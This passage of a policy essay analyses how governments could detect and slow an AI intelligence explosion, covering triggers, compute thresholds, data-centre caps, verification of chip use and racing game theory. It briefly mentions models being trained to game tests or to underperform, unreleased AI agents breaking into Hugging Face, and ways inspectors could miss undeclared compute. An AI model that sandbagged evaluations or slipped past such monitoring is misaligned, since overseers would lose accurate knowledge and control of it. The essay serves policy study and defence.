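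Measuring growth adds a further delay. The US government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's output about a month after the quarter ends, then revises it for years. One unusual quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change, so economists wait for more data. The committee that dates American recessions did not announce until December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007.

Legislatures vary the most in how quickly they act. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 40 months later. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year after the governor signed it. The White House took about four months after Anthropic's warning about Mythos to produce a voluntary framework. Congress can act much faster in a visible emergency. In March 2020 it passed a $2 trillion relief law within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency. But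 by then people could see hospitals filling up, and the law mostly sent out money, which is easier than inspecting AI research.

If a company uses a model for two months before releasing it, other firms need only a year to put it to work, and statisticians take four more months to confirm the effect, legislators would get their proof after 18 months. Chan and colleagues think the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold in about the same time if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back.

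### Three months or twelve

If the pace rises tenfold in 18 months at a steady rate, then over d months it is multiplied by

10^(d/18)

A 12-month delay between the signal and the rule lets the pace rise about 4.6-fold. A three-month delay lets it rise about 1.5-fold.

The progress made before a new rule arrives matters too, because the rule can't easily undo it. Suppose the signal comes when AI is advancing twice as fast as today. If the rule arrived 12 months later, AI would be advancing more than nine times as fast as today, and the company would have made 4.7 years' worth of progress at today's pace since the signal. If it arrived after three months, AI would be advancing 2.9 times as fast, and the company would have made about seven months' worth.

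Assuming a steady rate overstates how much time governments would have to respond. In the earlier formula, which gave 17 months, the pace rises slowly at first and then ever faster. It takes about nine and a half months to double, but only another seven and a half to reach ten times today's pace. A government that took a year to respond to the doubling would act after the pace had already reached that level. One that took three months would still act at about 2.9 times today's pace. If r is below 1, however, the speed-up fades by itself and a slow response does much less harm.

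Toner and colleagues suggest that the slowness of the wider economy might also help. AI that is excellent at AI research may still need new data, or a lot of trial and error, before it can do much in medicine or manufacturing. Governments could then use the lag between automated research and large effects elsewhere to prepare. Chan and colleagues similarly note that AI could surpass people in narrow fields, such as mathematics, long before it did so in general. These are good reasons to expect more time for retraining schemes and tax reform. The lag helps much less with dangers that begin inside the AI company, such as losing control of a model or having it stolen, and governments can use it only if they know it has started.

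### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Winter and Bullock give examples of governments acting in ignorance, including the home-taping law that personal computers made obsolete and America's hands-off approach to the early internet, which they think has held up better. They add that regulation tends to persist, so an early mistake may be hard to correct.

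AI would become harder to control as companies built data centres and customers reorganised around new models. A less familiar reason is that AI researchers would lose most of their influence once AI could do their jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that researchers have influence today because companies need them, and that they could use it by refusing to work for companies that cross agreed red lines. Employees who signed the July letter on pacing therefore have more power to enforce its demands now than they would in the middle of an explosion.

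Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, since some of them will be wrong. For most technologies, governments have years to try a policy, see what happens and revise it. An intelligence explosion might leave time for only one or two revisions, which would make the advice harder to follow but more valuable. A temporary limit on one practice, with a review date, fits the advice better than a permanent ban or a promise not to regulate.

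### Two ways to be wrong

A government can err by acting on a false alarm or by missing a real one. Winter and Bullock use nuclear power as an example of the first error. They argue that excessive regulation kept it from being cheap, and that air pollution from other fuels has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people as a result. Some of the losses from holding back harmless AI would be equally hard to see.

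If a government misses a real alarm, humans could lose control of AI systems or a small group could use them to seize power, and either outcome may be irreversible. Missing the alarm could also lead to bad regulation later. Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government to panic once it understands what is happening and to write harsh or incompetent rules.

If C is the cost of acting on a false alarm and L is the loss from missing a real one, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds

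C / (C + L)

If L is ten times C, a government should act once the probability that the alarm is real reaches about 9%. If the two are equal, it should wait until the alarm is more likely than not to be real. A response that does less harm in a false alarm lowers C, which justifies acting on weaker evidence.

Institutions have underestimated fast growth before. According to Winter and Bullock, epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 because it was then less prevalent than flu. But the growth rate mattered far more than the current number of infections, since infections that double every three days multiply about a thousandfold in a month. The International Energy Agency made a similar mistake with solar power. For over a decade, it repeatedly forecast that growth would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year, or about ninefold in ten years.

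Japan is the opposite case. In the 1980s its economy looked set to overtake America's, as Chicago Booth Review's *Why Capitalism Stopped Working in Japan* (2025) recalls, but the bubble burst in the early 1990s and decades of stagnation followed. A preview version of Winter and Bullock's essay noted that economists partly blame over-investment by people who had expected the boom to continue. Unfortunately, the published essay omits this example, and the two that remain both favour acting early. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Predicting Economic Booms in Japan and China* (2019) notes that when Japan's growth collapsed, this reduced other countries' fears as well as Japan's own hopes.

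Three hand-picked cases can't show which error is more common, but they suggest asking what drives the growth and what would stop it. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, and solar panels got cheaper as factories made more of them. Japan grew partly by catching up with richer countries, which becomes harder as the gap closes. For AI research, the questions are whether r stays above 1 and whether chips run short, and a trigger should measure both as directly as possible.

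### Choosing a trigger

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that no existing real-time indicator would give early warning of a rapid gain in AI capabilities. Candidate indicators differ in how early they would signal a gain, how easily somebody could manipulate them, and who could see them.

| Possible trigger | When it would fire | How someone could game it | Who can observe it |
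|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tasks | Early, because AI gains a skill before companies rely on it | Train a model for the test, or have it underperform | Outside testers, if they can use unreleased models |
| Share of AI research automated | As the loop gets stronger | Redefine the tasks, or leave a person nominally in charge | The company, and auditors with access |
| Developers' use of compute | As companies move chips to AI researchers | Relabel the work, or spread it among suppliers | The company in detail, outsiders roughly |
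| Real interest rates | When investors start to expect explosive growth | Hard for one company to influence | Anyone, daily |
| Nordhaus's tests | After heavy investment, possibly before output jumps | Hard to game | Anyone, after statisticians publish the data |
| Output | Last | Hard to game | Anyone, after a month or more |

The early signals are the easiest to manipulate, while those that are hardest to manipulate come late or are hard to interpret. Real interest rates (rates after inflation) can give an early signal, but an ambiguous one. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes real rates up. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument about advanced AI in 2023. Under a common assumption about how savers value future income, a 10% chance that next year's growth will be 30% instead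 of 3% would raise the real rate by about two percentage points. But government borrowing or an ordinary investment boom can also raise rates, and investors can't react to a speed-up that a company has kept secret.

William Nordhaus, another economist, proposed looking for signs of an approaching "economic singularity" in standard economic statistics. Among other signs, productivity growth should accelerate, capital should earn a growing share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. He concluded in 2021 that no singularity was near. His tests are a useful check on claims about AI, since a company can't pass them by improving its models' benchmark scores. As an early warning, they have the same problem as interest rates, because a boom in data centres alone can raise the computer share of capital.

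Output is the slowest signal, even when the definition is clear. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests that the world might agree never to grow more than about five times as fast as in 2023, or roughly 15% a year. It also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so a government that waited for the doubling would act only after four years of growth at that rate.

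Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, give the most warning. Toner and colleagues rank AI research skills from engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, up to setting a research strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Waiting for evidence on those skills might leave very little time to act, because AI may show little progress on the hardest ones until shortly before it can do everything. They suggest instead watching how quickly AI improves at the lower-ranked skills. That is a reasonable substitute, but rapid progress in engineering doesn't show whether AI will learn research judgement as easily.

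MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a trigger closer to the loop, under which an intelligence explosion would officially begin once AI had automated 50% of machine learning researchers' labour. They want people to agree on such a point beforehand, because otherwise each advance may look too modest to justify a response. If people did the remaining half of the work at their old speed, this trigger would be met at about the time the pace of research doubled.

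Any measure of how much research AI has automated needs a careful definition. As AI takes over some tasks, researchers may keep finding new ones that only people can do, which Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie". AI could then be doing 90% of what researchers did in 2024 but only 40% of what research involves by that point. A regulator should fix the list of tasks in advance and also track the new work. If nearly all the old tasks are automated and the pace of research hasn't changed, new bottlenecks have probably replaced them.

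Compute records are a good check on what companies report about automation. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power used for experiments designed mainly by people with that used for experiments designed mainly by AI. A company might exaggerate its AI's abilities to investors or play them down to regulators, but it is unlikely to use scarce chips on ideas it doesn't trust. In their paper on metrics, Chan and colleagues think outsiders could start using public sources to estimate how companies divide their compute, though a legal trigger would need the companies' own records.

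### Combining weak signals

Even an accurate trigger can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose an explosion has a 5% chance of beginning in any given year, and a trigger fires in 90% of the years when one begins and in 10% of the years when none does. Real alarms then occur in 4.5% of years and false ones in 9.5%, so about two alarms in three are false. After a few false alarms, officials might ignore the next alarm.

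A government could reduce false alarms by using three such triggers and acting only when at least two fire. It would catch 97% of explosions, and the false alarm rate in other years would fall from 10% to 2.8%. About two alarms in three would be real. These figures assume that the triggers' errors are independent, which wouldn't be entirely true, since a single investment boom could set off several triggers. Benchmarks, auditors' estimates of automation and compute records make a good combination because a company would have to manipulate them in different ways.

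The response should also come in stages. After a single signal, a company could be required to admit auditors and report every month, which would do little harm if the signal proved false. If two signals agreed, a waiting period between model generations could begin. More severe measures should require evidence that the pace is still rising.

Even good data may not settle the argument. Toner and colleagues found that experts who expected fast progress and experts who expected a plateau could both explain away contrary evidence. The first group treats a failure as a software problem that developers will soon fix, while the second treats a success as proof that AI has mastered only the easy tasks. If both groups agree on a trigger beforehand, they have to say what evidence they would accept before they know which side it will favour.

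A trigger also gives companies a reason to share less information. Some participants with government experience told the workshop that AI companies already share information informally, and Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal duties could put lawyers in charge of what companies disclose. A government could reduce that risk by keeping penalties for false reports separate from the response to an alarm, so that an honest company is never fined just because its research speeds up.

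### Work that later AI can't do

One objection to preparing now is that better AI could solve these problems later. On this view, superintelligent AI can write the policies if it turns out to be safe, and the policies won't matter if it doesn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, searching for drugs by hand today will achieve little. They would also mostly leave work on nanotechnology until later.

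They argue that other work can't wait, mainly because some dangers come before the AI that could deal with them. For example, a group could use moderately advanced AI to take over a country, and would then control whatever more capable AI came later. Some useful steps also take years, however good the advice is, because governments must negotiate treaties, officials must learn the subject, and elected leaders usually serve out their terms.

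They argue that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it got there first. A country would rather be sure of 20% of the world's future resources than have a 20% chance of all of them. Once a country had won, it would no longer have this reason to share.

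The argument is strongest when both sides think they might lose. Suppose the value of resources to a country rises with their square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good. A country with a 50% chance of winning would then accept any guaranteed share above 25%. If it came to believe its chance was 80%, it would demand at least 64%. Its rival, with a 20% chance, would accept as little as 4%, so a deal would still be possible, but on much worse terms for the side behind. The most equal agreements are therefore available early. The winner might still break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that a binding deal is possible in principle.

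Early rules can also preserve mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to settle norms for space now, because the last major agreement has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, but a bad agreement could last just as long. By their own account, someone preparing in 1925 for the next century's discoveries would not have foreseen many of the most important ones.

The safest work to start early is work that takes a long time and doesn't depend on details nobody yet knows. Training officials to use AI meets both conditions, and so does removing the security and purchasing rules that kept many civil servants from using the best models. Deciding now what legal rights a conscious AI should have would depend on such details, though a government could already decide who would investigate the question.

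### Binding a government in advance

A trigger is useful only if it leads to action. Legislators can write a rule that takes effect automatically when an agency certifies that the condition has been met, or give officials standby powers that they can use only after that certification. To limit the damage from a false alarm, legislators can add a sunset clause, which makes the law expire on a set date unless they renew it.

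But a legislature can always repeal its own promises. A 2010 American law orders automatic spending cuts when Congress adds to the deficit, but Congress has repeatedly cancelled or postponed them. Other automatic cuts, set up in 2011, did take effect in 2013 because the parties couldn't agree on a replacement. An AI trigger would be more likely to hold if, like the 2011 cuts, its limit applied unless both chambers voted to stop it. The limit would then need to be roughly right from the start, because the same deadlock would keep a bad one in place.

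Sunset clauses often fail because renewal becomes routine. In 2001 Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Standby powers can also outlast their purpose. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than four decades later. Requiring a separate vote on each AI power, and a new report from the auditors before every renewal, would make routine renewal harder.

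An administration that wanted growth to continue could also refuse to certify that the condition has been met. The law could instead require an independent panel to decide within a few weeks and publish its reasons. But Winter and Bullock note that the Supreme Court has recently limited how much rule-making Congress can delegate, so an American law would need to spell out the condition and the response in some detail. That makes the law harder to update when the technology changes.

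Rehearsals would expose some of these problems before they mattered. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy's judgement that even a 24-hour deadline for the real decision would have led to a far riskier choice. People who have practised can make better decisions at speed. An exercise could give officials a set of invented company reports, some of them misleading, and measure the time until an order reached the company's data centres. If that took 12 months, the government would know it needed an earlier trigger or a simpler response.

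An exercise changes nothing unless somebody has to act on the results. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a rehearsal for a flu pandemic. It revealed shortages of medical supplies and confusion over which agency was in charge. Both problems returned the following year with COVID-19.

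## Can controls on computing power and AI use work?

An order to slow automated research has to apply to something officials can find. Most proposals target computing power, because chips are objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, install and cool, while algorithms and trained models can be copied in seconds.

### Why chips are the usual point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for governing AI through compute. Large AI projects are easy to detect because they often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Governments can deny someone access to chips, which is much harder to do with data or algorithms. They can also measure compute precisely. Finally, very few firms control the supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes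 nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns.

A government could use these facts to see who is developing which AI systems, to direct chips towards useful work, or to enforce a ban. Sastry and colleagues also warned that small specialised models can be dangerous, and that controls on compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power. They would therefore exempt small-scale computing from the controls.

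Frontier AI projects are still hard to hide because they use so many chips. By early 2025, frontier development already used close to hundreds of thousands, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). However, the link between computing power and danger has weakened, because algorithms keep improving and AI research depends on much more than the largest training run.

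### How a training threshold wears out

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The number stands in for capability, which is harder to measure before a model exists. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If a model takes C operations to train today and algorithms become k times more efficient each year, an equally capable model will take

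C / k^t

operations after t years. The table starts from 10^26.

| Years from now | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The faster rate is close to the current one, a doubling every 4.5 months, which comes to slightly more than six-fold a year. At that rate, if a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would need about ten months to train the original model, then two years later it could train an equally capable one in eight days. After three years, training such a model would take little more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. These figures may overstate what small projects could do, because some new methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

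A fixed threshold also becomes more of a burden as chips get cheaper, because companies well behind the frontier start to cross it with models that no longer worry anyone.

Regulators can keep lowering the computing threshold as algorithms improve. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can change that figure without a new law. To keep pace, the Commission would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds a year at the slower rate in the table, or by five-sixths at the faster one. At the faster rate, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to about 2 × 10^23 in three and a half years. Sixteen H100 chips can perform that many operations in a year, so inspectors would have to monitor university departments.

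Baker and colleagues conclude that compute limits cannot hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They suggest overseeing the largest projects to learn what new models can do, then preparing defences before those abilities spread. Governments could gain more time by restricting the production and purchase of chips, or perhaps the most compute-heavy experiments, but the drawbacks would be large.

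Thresholds are therefore better for deciding who must report than for deciding what to ban. A company knows before training begins how many operations it plans to use, and an unnecessary report is only a small burden. Banning a model unnecessarily does much more harm, and a ban that misses a dangerous model gives false reassurance.

### Compute that a training threshold does not count

An automated researcher is a trained model, so the operations used to run it don't count towards a threshold on training. This leaves out a lot of computation. A model with 100 billion active parameters (the numbers it uses for each token) performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. If OpenAI used such a model to generate its estimated 10^13 tokens a day, the model would perform 2 × 10^24 operations a day and reach 10^26 in 50 days without any training.

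A threshold for single training runs also misses experiments. Ten thousand experiments of 10^22 operations each add up to 10^26, yet each one is only a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of models it released. SB 53 closes part of the gap by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems, but it doesn't count the compute used to run AI systems that do research.

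A software-driven intelligence explosion could therefore advance far before anyone crossed a training threshold. A limit on a company's total compute would cover all of its computing, but it would not distinguish between compute used to answer customers' requests for recipes and compute used to run AI researchers.

### Limits on workloads and internal use

A more selective rule would pause only particular research jobs in a data centre. Chan and colleagues want governments to work out how to do this with data-centre operators and AI companies before an emergency. The direct cost need not be large, because developers regularly save copies of their work and can restart from the last one. If an hour on one chip is worth $2, a week's pause on 100,000 chips would waste about $34 million, or less if the operator could rent the chips to somebody else in the meantime.

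IFP would have companies reassign chips and staff instead of leaving them idle. For example, a company that crossed a risk threshold would have incentives to serve more customers or work on safety. IFP notes that AI might still advance much faster than today under this policy.

An auditor could more easily check that a company had moved chips to serving customers than that it had moved them to safety research. Customers pay for what they use, so the auditor could compare the company's claims with its invoices, but safety research has no outside customer to invoice.

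Enforcing these controls also requires identifying what the chips are being used for. According to Baker and colleagues, measurements such as power use may allow inspectors to distinguish developing a model from deploying it. But inspectors could not tell from these measurements whether a deployed model was answering customers or designing its successor. To find out, a regulator would need the developer's own records of which teams and AI agents were using the chips.

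Limits on internal use avoid some of this difficulty because they apply to the model. A government could require an independent evaluation before a developer uses a new model in its own research, an option Chan and colleagues raise. Accredited private auditors or a public body could do the evaluation. The rule might cover only the companies whose models are best at AI research, or every company whose model exceeds a fixed level of research ability. A rule for the leaders would never go out of date, but once they had moved past a dangerous level of ability, it wouldn't cover companies that reached that level later. A fixed threshold would cover those companies too, though it requires a good test of research ability.

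Such a rule applies directly to the research loop and doesn't become weaker when chips or algorithms improve. It depends heavily on honest records and on staff who are free to talk. IFP thinks a government may already be able to enforce rules on its own companies through the threat of legal action, without new technology. An American inspector could demand documents from Anthropic or OpenAI and question their employees under oath, but has no such access to laboratories in other countries.

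### Caps on chips and power

A cap on total chips or electricity requires much less inside information. But it restricts every use of AI, including defence and medicine, which is why IFP opposes a ban on new data centres.

How much a cap would slow research depends on how the extra chips would have been used. Suppose a company would have tripled its compute over the next year, but a cap prevents it from adding any. If the extra chips would only have run experiments, progress after a year is 61% as fast as without the cap, according to the formula from Greenblatt that Tadepalli used. If AI does all the research, the extra chips would also have run AI researchers, and progress is only a third as fast.

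No country has capped computing power to slow AI research. But Texas and dozens of American towns restricted data centres in 2026 for other reasons, and their experience is useful for judging how a cap might work.

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the main Texas power grid until state agencies had audited them. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that data centres made up about 90% of the requests. Abbott's reasons included affordable energy, a reliable grid and water supplies. The grid operator postponed its study of how much power it could supply to the first batch of projects.

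The order covered AI, cryptocurrency and ordinary cloud computing. It might not apply to the roughly 50 counties outside the main grid, or to sites that generate all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) reported critics' complaints that the pause had no clear timeline or means of enforcement and missed most mid-size projects, although the order as written covered data centres of any size.

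Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, promised to ban all data-centre approvals until the legislature passed new protections, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*. She takes office on 19 January 2027, shortly after the audit is due to end, and the legislature sits until May.

Even a strict moratorium might let a lot of construction continue. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an estimate by the research firm Modo Energy that Texas has about 25 gigawatts of projects under construction, 4.6 gigawatts with permits and 90 gigawatts at earlier stages. Hinojosa said in an interview that her moratorium would not affect projects with permits. If the 25 gigawatts all went to AI, they could run nearly 18 million H100 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and supporting equipment.

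The local votes on 3 November were even more one-sided. Voters in 10 states decided 41 measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected mandatory public hearings for large industrial projects. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports a count by the election website Ballotpedia in which 46 of the 47 measures decided during the year went against developers.

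Many of the successful measures were narrower than the bans or halts to construction that Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes them as. A common type capped a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some lasted only 180 days. Others required voters' approval for a project. At least six localities banned construction outright, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that the bans won 76% of the vote in Urbana, Ohio, and 77% in Hubbard, Ohio, two of those localities.

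These limits are a poor match for the risks of automated research. A 25-megawatt site could run about 18,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in a little over five months. One Kansas measure bans sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, so whether a site is banned depends on its cooling system rather than its number of chips. State law also often protects projects that already have approval. According to National Law Review, existing data centres are likely to face less competition and may charge higher rents, which would help companies that already have plenty of compute.

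Stopping construction also takes one to three years to reduce the supply of chips, so it would slow a long AI boom but not a loop of software improvements already running on installed chips.

Still, physical limits passed quickly once voters connected them with electricity bills and water. In an exit poll that CNA cites, 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their community. The Texas audit could also help a future AI regulator. Abbott told the agencies to collect each project's expected power use, financing and owners. That would be a good start on a register of large computing sites, though he did not ask what the computers would be used for.

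### Restricting who may use a model

Once a company has trained a model, the company or a government can limit who uses it. This works best when the model stays on the company's servers, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

In September 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the first of its models to do so. It limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, Axios reported, and the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. This let most people use the model for other work without access to its most dangerous functions. There is no good public evidence of how many attacks the restriction prevented, and it depends on the model continuing to refuse such requests.

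It also did not limit OpenAI's own use of its models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased, so limits on customers could not have stopped them.

The US government intervened more directly in June, when it temporarily suspended foreign access to Anthropic models. Such a suspension keeps foreign attackers from using the models while it lasts. If it covers everyone abroad, it also prevents hospitals and banks in friendly countries from using them to find flaws in their own systems.

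How much time such a restriction gains depends on how soon others build something similar. IFP puts the Chinese lag at about eight months. In August it expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos widely by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare. IFP also estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months. At that rate they would triple over an eight-month lag, so attackers might have a much stronger model soon after defenders had caught up with the previous one.

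The June suspension could therefore delay a danger but not remove it. It was useful only if defenders used the time to repair vulnerable systems. IFP argues that with secure systems and fast repairs, Mythos need not have led to government restrictions. The suspension also did not noticeably slow research. METR's data from August to October show Anthropic's models improving faster than before.

Release controls can make an intelligence explosion harder to see. If a company can't sell its best model, it can still use that model to build the next one, and outsiders lose their chance to test it. A government that restricts release should therefore also require an outside evaluation of internal use.

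### What inspectors could check

Domestic rules can rely on courts and company records, but rival governments need to verify each other's compliance. Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, consider how to check projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. An inspector would need to establish that:

- the developer really did the computing work it declared;
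- that work complied with the rules;
- no large amount of other work ran on the declared chips;
- there were no large undeclared clusters.

The system is about as strong as the weakest of these checks. For example, knowing everything about one data centre is of little use if nobody declared another.

They describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

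| Layer | What it could detect | What exists today | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A model or output that did not come from the declared code and data | Early versions on chips from several makers | Much stronger security, and perhaps replacement of existing chips |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips that doesn't match the declared work | Designs and research proposals | Trusted devices and ways to interpret the data; for full coverage, redesigned hardware |
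| Power and other sensors | More computing than the declared work requires | Ordinary meters and early methods for repeating parts of a job | Accurate predictions of power use, and secure computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach an employee knows about | Long use in other fields | Safe contact with inspectors and protection from reprisals |
| Staff interviews | Accounts that contradict each other or the records | Long use in other fields | Agreed questions that protect secrets |
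| National intelligence | Undeclared data centres and forbidden projects | Existing agencies | More attention to foreign chips and AI companies |

The first layer would give inspectors the most detail. A security feature called Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed test on secret material without either seeing the other's part. An inspector could learn that a model had passed a safety test without receiving the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But researchers have repeatedly broken leading chipmakers' security features, and designers often put speed ahead of security. If existing chips proved untrustworthy, replacing just four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

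Separate devices would avoid some of that expense because technicians could add them to existing data centres. Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared job on computers they trusted and check whether the results matched. The readings would never be exact. If a country had a million chips and the measurements were accurate to within 2%, inspectors could not account for the use of the equivalent of 20,000 chips. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could perform 10^25 operations in about two weeks. An agreement with a low limit would therefore need much more accurate measurements than one with a high limit.

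Counting chips is more straightforward. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. If a share f of the chips is missing, a random sample of n chips will include at least one missing chip with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of a country's chips were missing, say 10,000 out of a million, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of noticing. To have the same chance of noticing a loss of 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000. The difficult part is compiling the first register, because it has to include chips that companies bought before anyone was keeping track.

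The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. But automated research would reduce the number of witnesses, so this kind of verification could weaken just as an agreement to slow such research became important. Some witnesses would remain, including managers and the people who build and maintain data centres.

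Using several layers together would make breaches much more likely to be detected. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a breach, at least one would detect it seven times out of eight. Because some alarms would be ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand a temporary shutdown. Chips could also be designed to block forbidden work, though whoever controlled that function could disable another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

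The technical layers were still immature in August 2026. IFP found that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification. It thought governments that wanted a reliable agreement immediately would probably need to carry out large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. A shutdown is the easiest limit to verify, since a data centre that uses almost no power isn't doing much research. Limiting automated research while keeping customers' services running requires tools that don't yet exist, so IFP warns that "pacing" research could in practice mean pausing it.

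IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry to build and test these tools. Teams would try them on small clusters under mock agreements, with prizes for exposing weaknesses. One precedent is Project Vela, a Cold War program in which the Pentagon's research agency developed ways to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Access to hardware is one obstacle, since a single rack of advanced AI equipment can cost more than $3 million and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. The work would still cost little compared with a frontier training run, and governments could begin it before agreeing on any limit.

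## Would companies and states hold back together?

With verification, each side can check whether the other is keeping to a limit, but neither will accept a limit if it expects to do better by racing. That expectation depends on how much each side thinks it would gain by winning, how dangerous it thinks the race is, and what it thinks the other will do.

### When racing pays

Suppose two equally advanced developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The table shows their payoffs in two versions of this choice, with A's listed first. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

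| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. If developer B holds back, developer A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, though both would prefer to hold back and get 3 each.

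In the stag hunt, A does best by making the same choice as B. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay in place, though any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same.

The two versions differ only in the payoff for racing alone, which depends on the danger. Suppose that winning is worth 5 if all goes well and nothing if AI causes a disaster. Racing alone is then worth 4 if the chance of disaster is 20%, and 2 if it is 60%. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at 40%. If a disaster counted as −5, that threshold would fall to 20%, which is below the one-in-four chance Amodei gives of AI's future going really badly. Evidence of danger that both sides believed could therefore make cooperation easier even before they signed an agreement.

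Governments may accept more danger than this suggests. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival, and recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

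Penalties can make holding back the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a developer that races faces a fine of 2, and inspectors catch it seven times out of eight. The expected fine of 1.75 cuts the payoff for racing from 4 to 2.25 if the other developer holds back, and from 1 to −0.75 if it doesn't. Holding back is now better in both cases. If inspectors caught it only one time in four, racing would still be better.

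A law also helps because there are more than two developers. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for when a model needs extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. If each of a company's eleven rivals were 90% likely to hold back, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would do so would be 31%. 80,000 Hours points out that a company that held back alone could lose customers, investors and its best researchers.

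No court can fine the United States or China in this way, so the penalty has to come from the rival, for example by dropping its own restraint. Suppose the two countries face the prisoner's dilemma every three months for two years. If both hold back, each gets 3 points a quarter, or 24 in total. A country that cheats from the start gets 4 points a quarter until its rival notices, and 1 point a quarter after that. If the rival notices after one quarter, the cheating country gets 11 in total. It would have to go unnoticed for at least six quarters to get more than 24.

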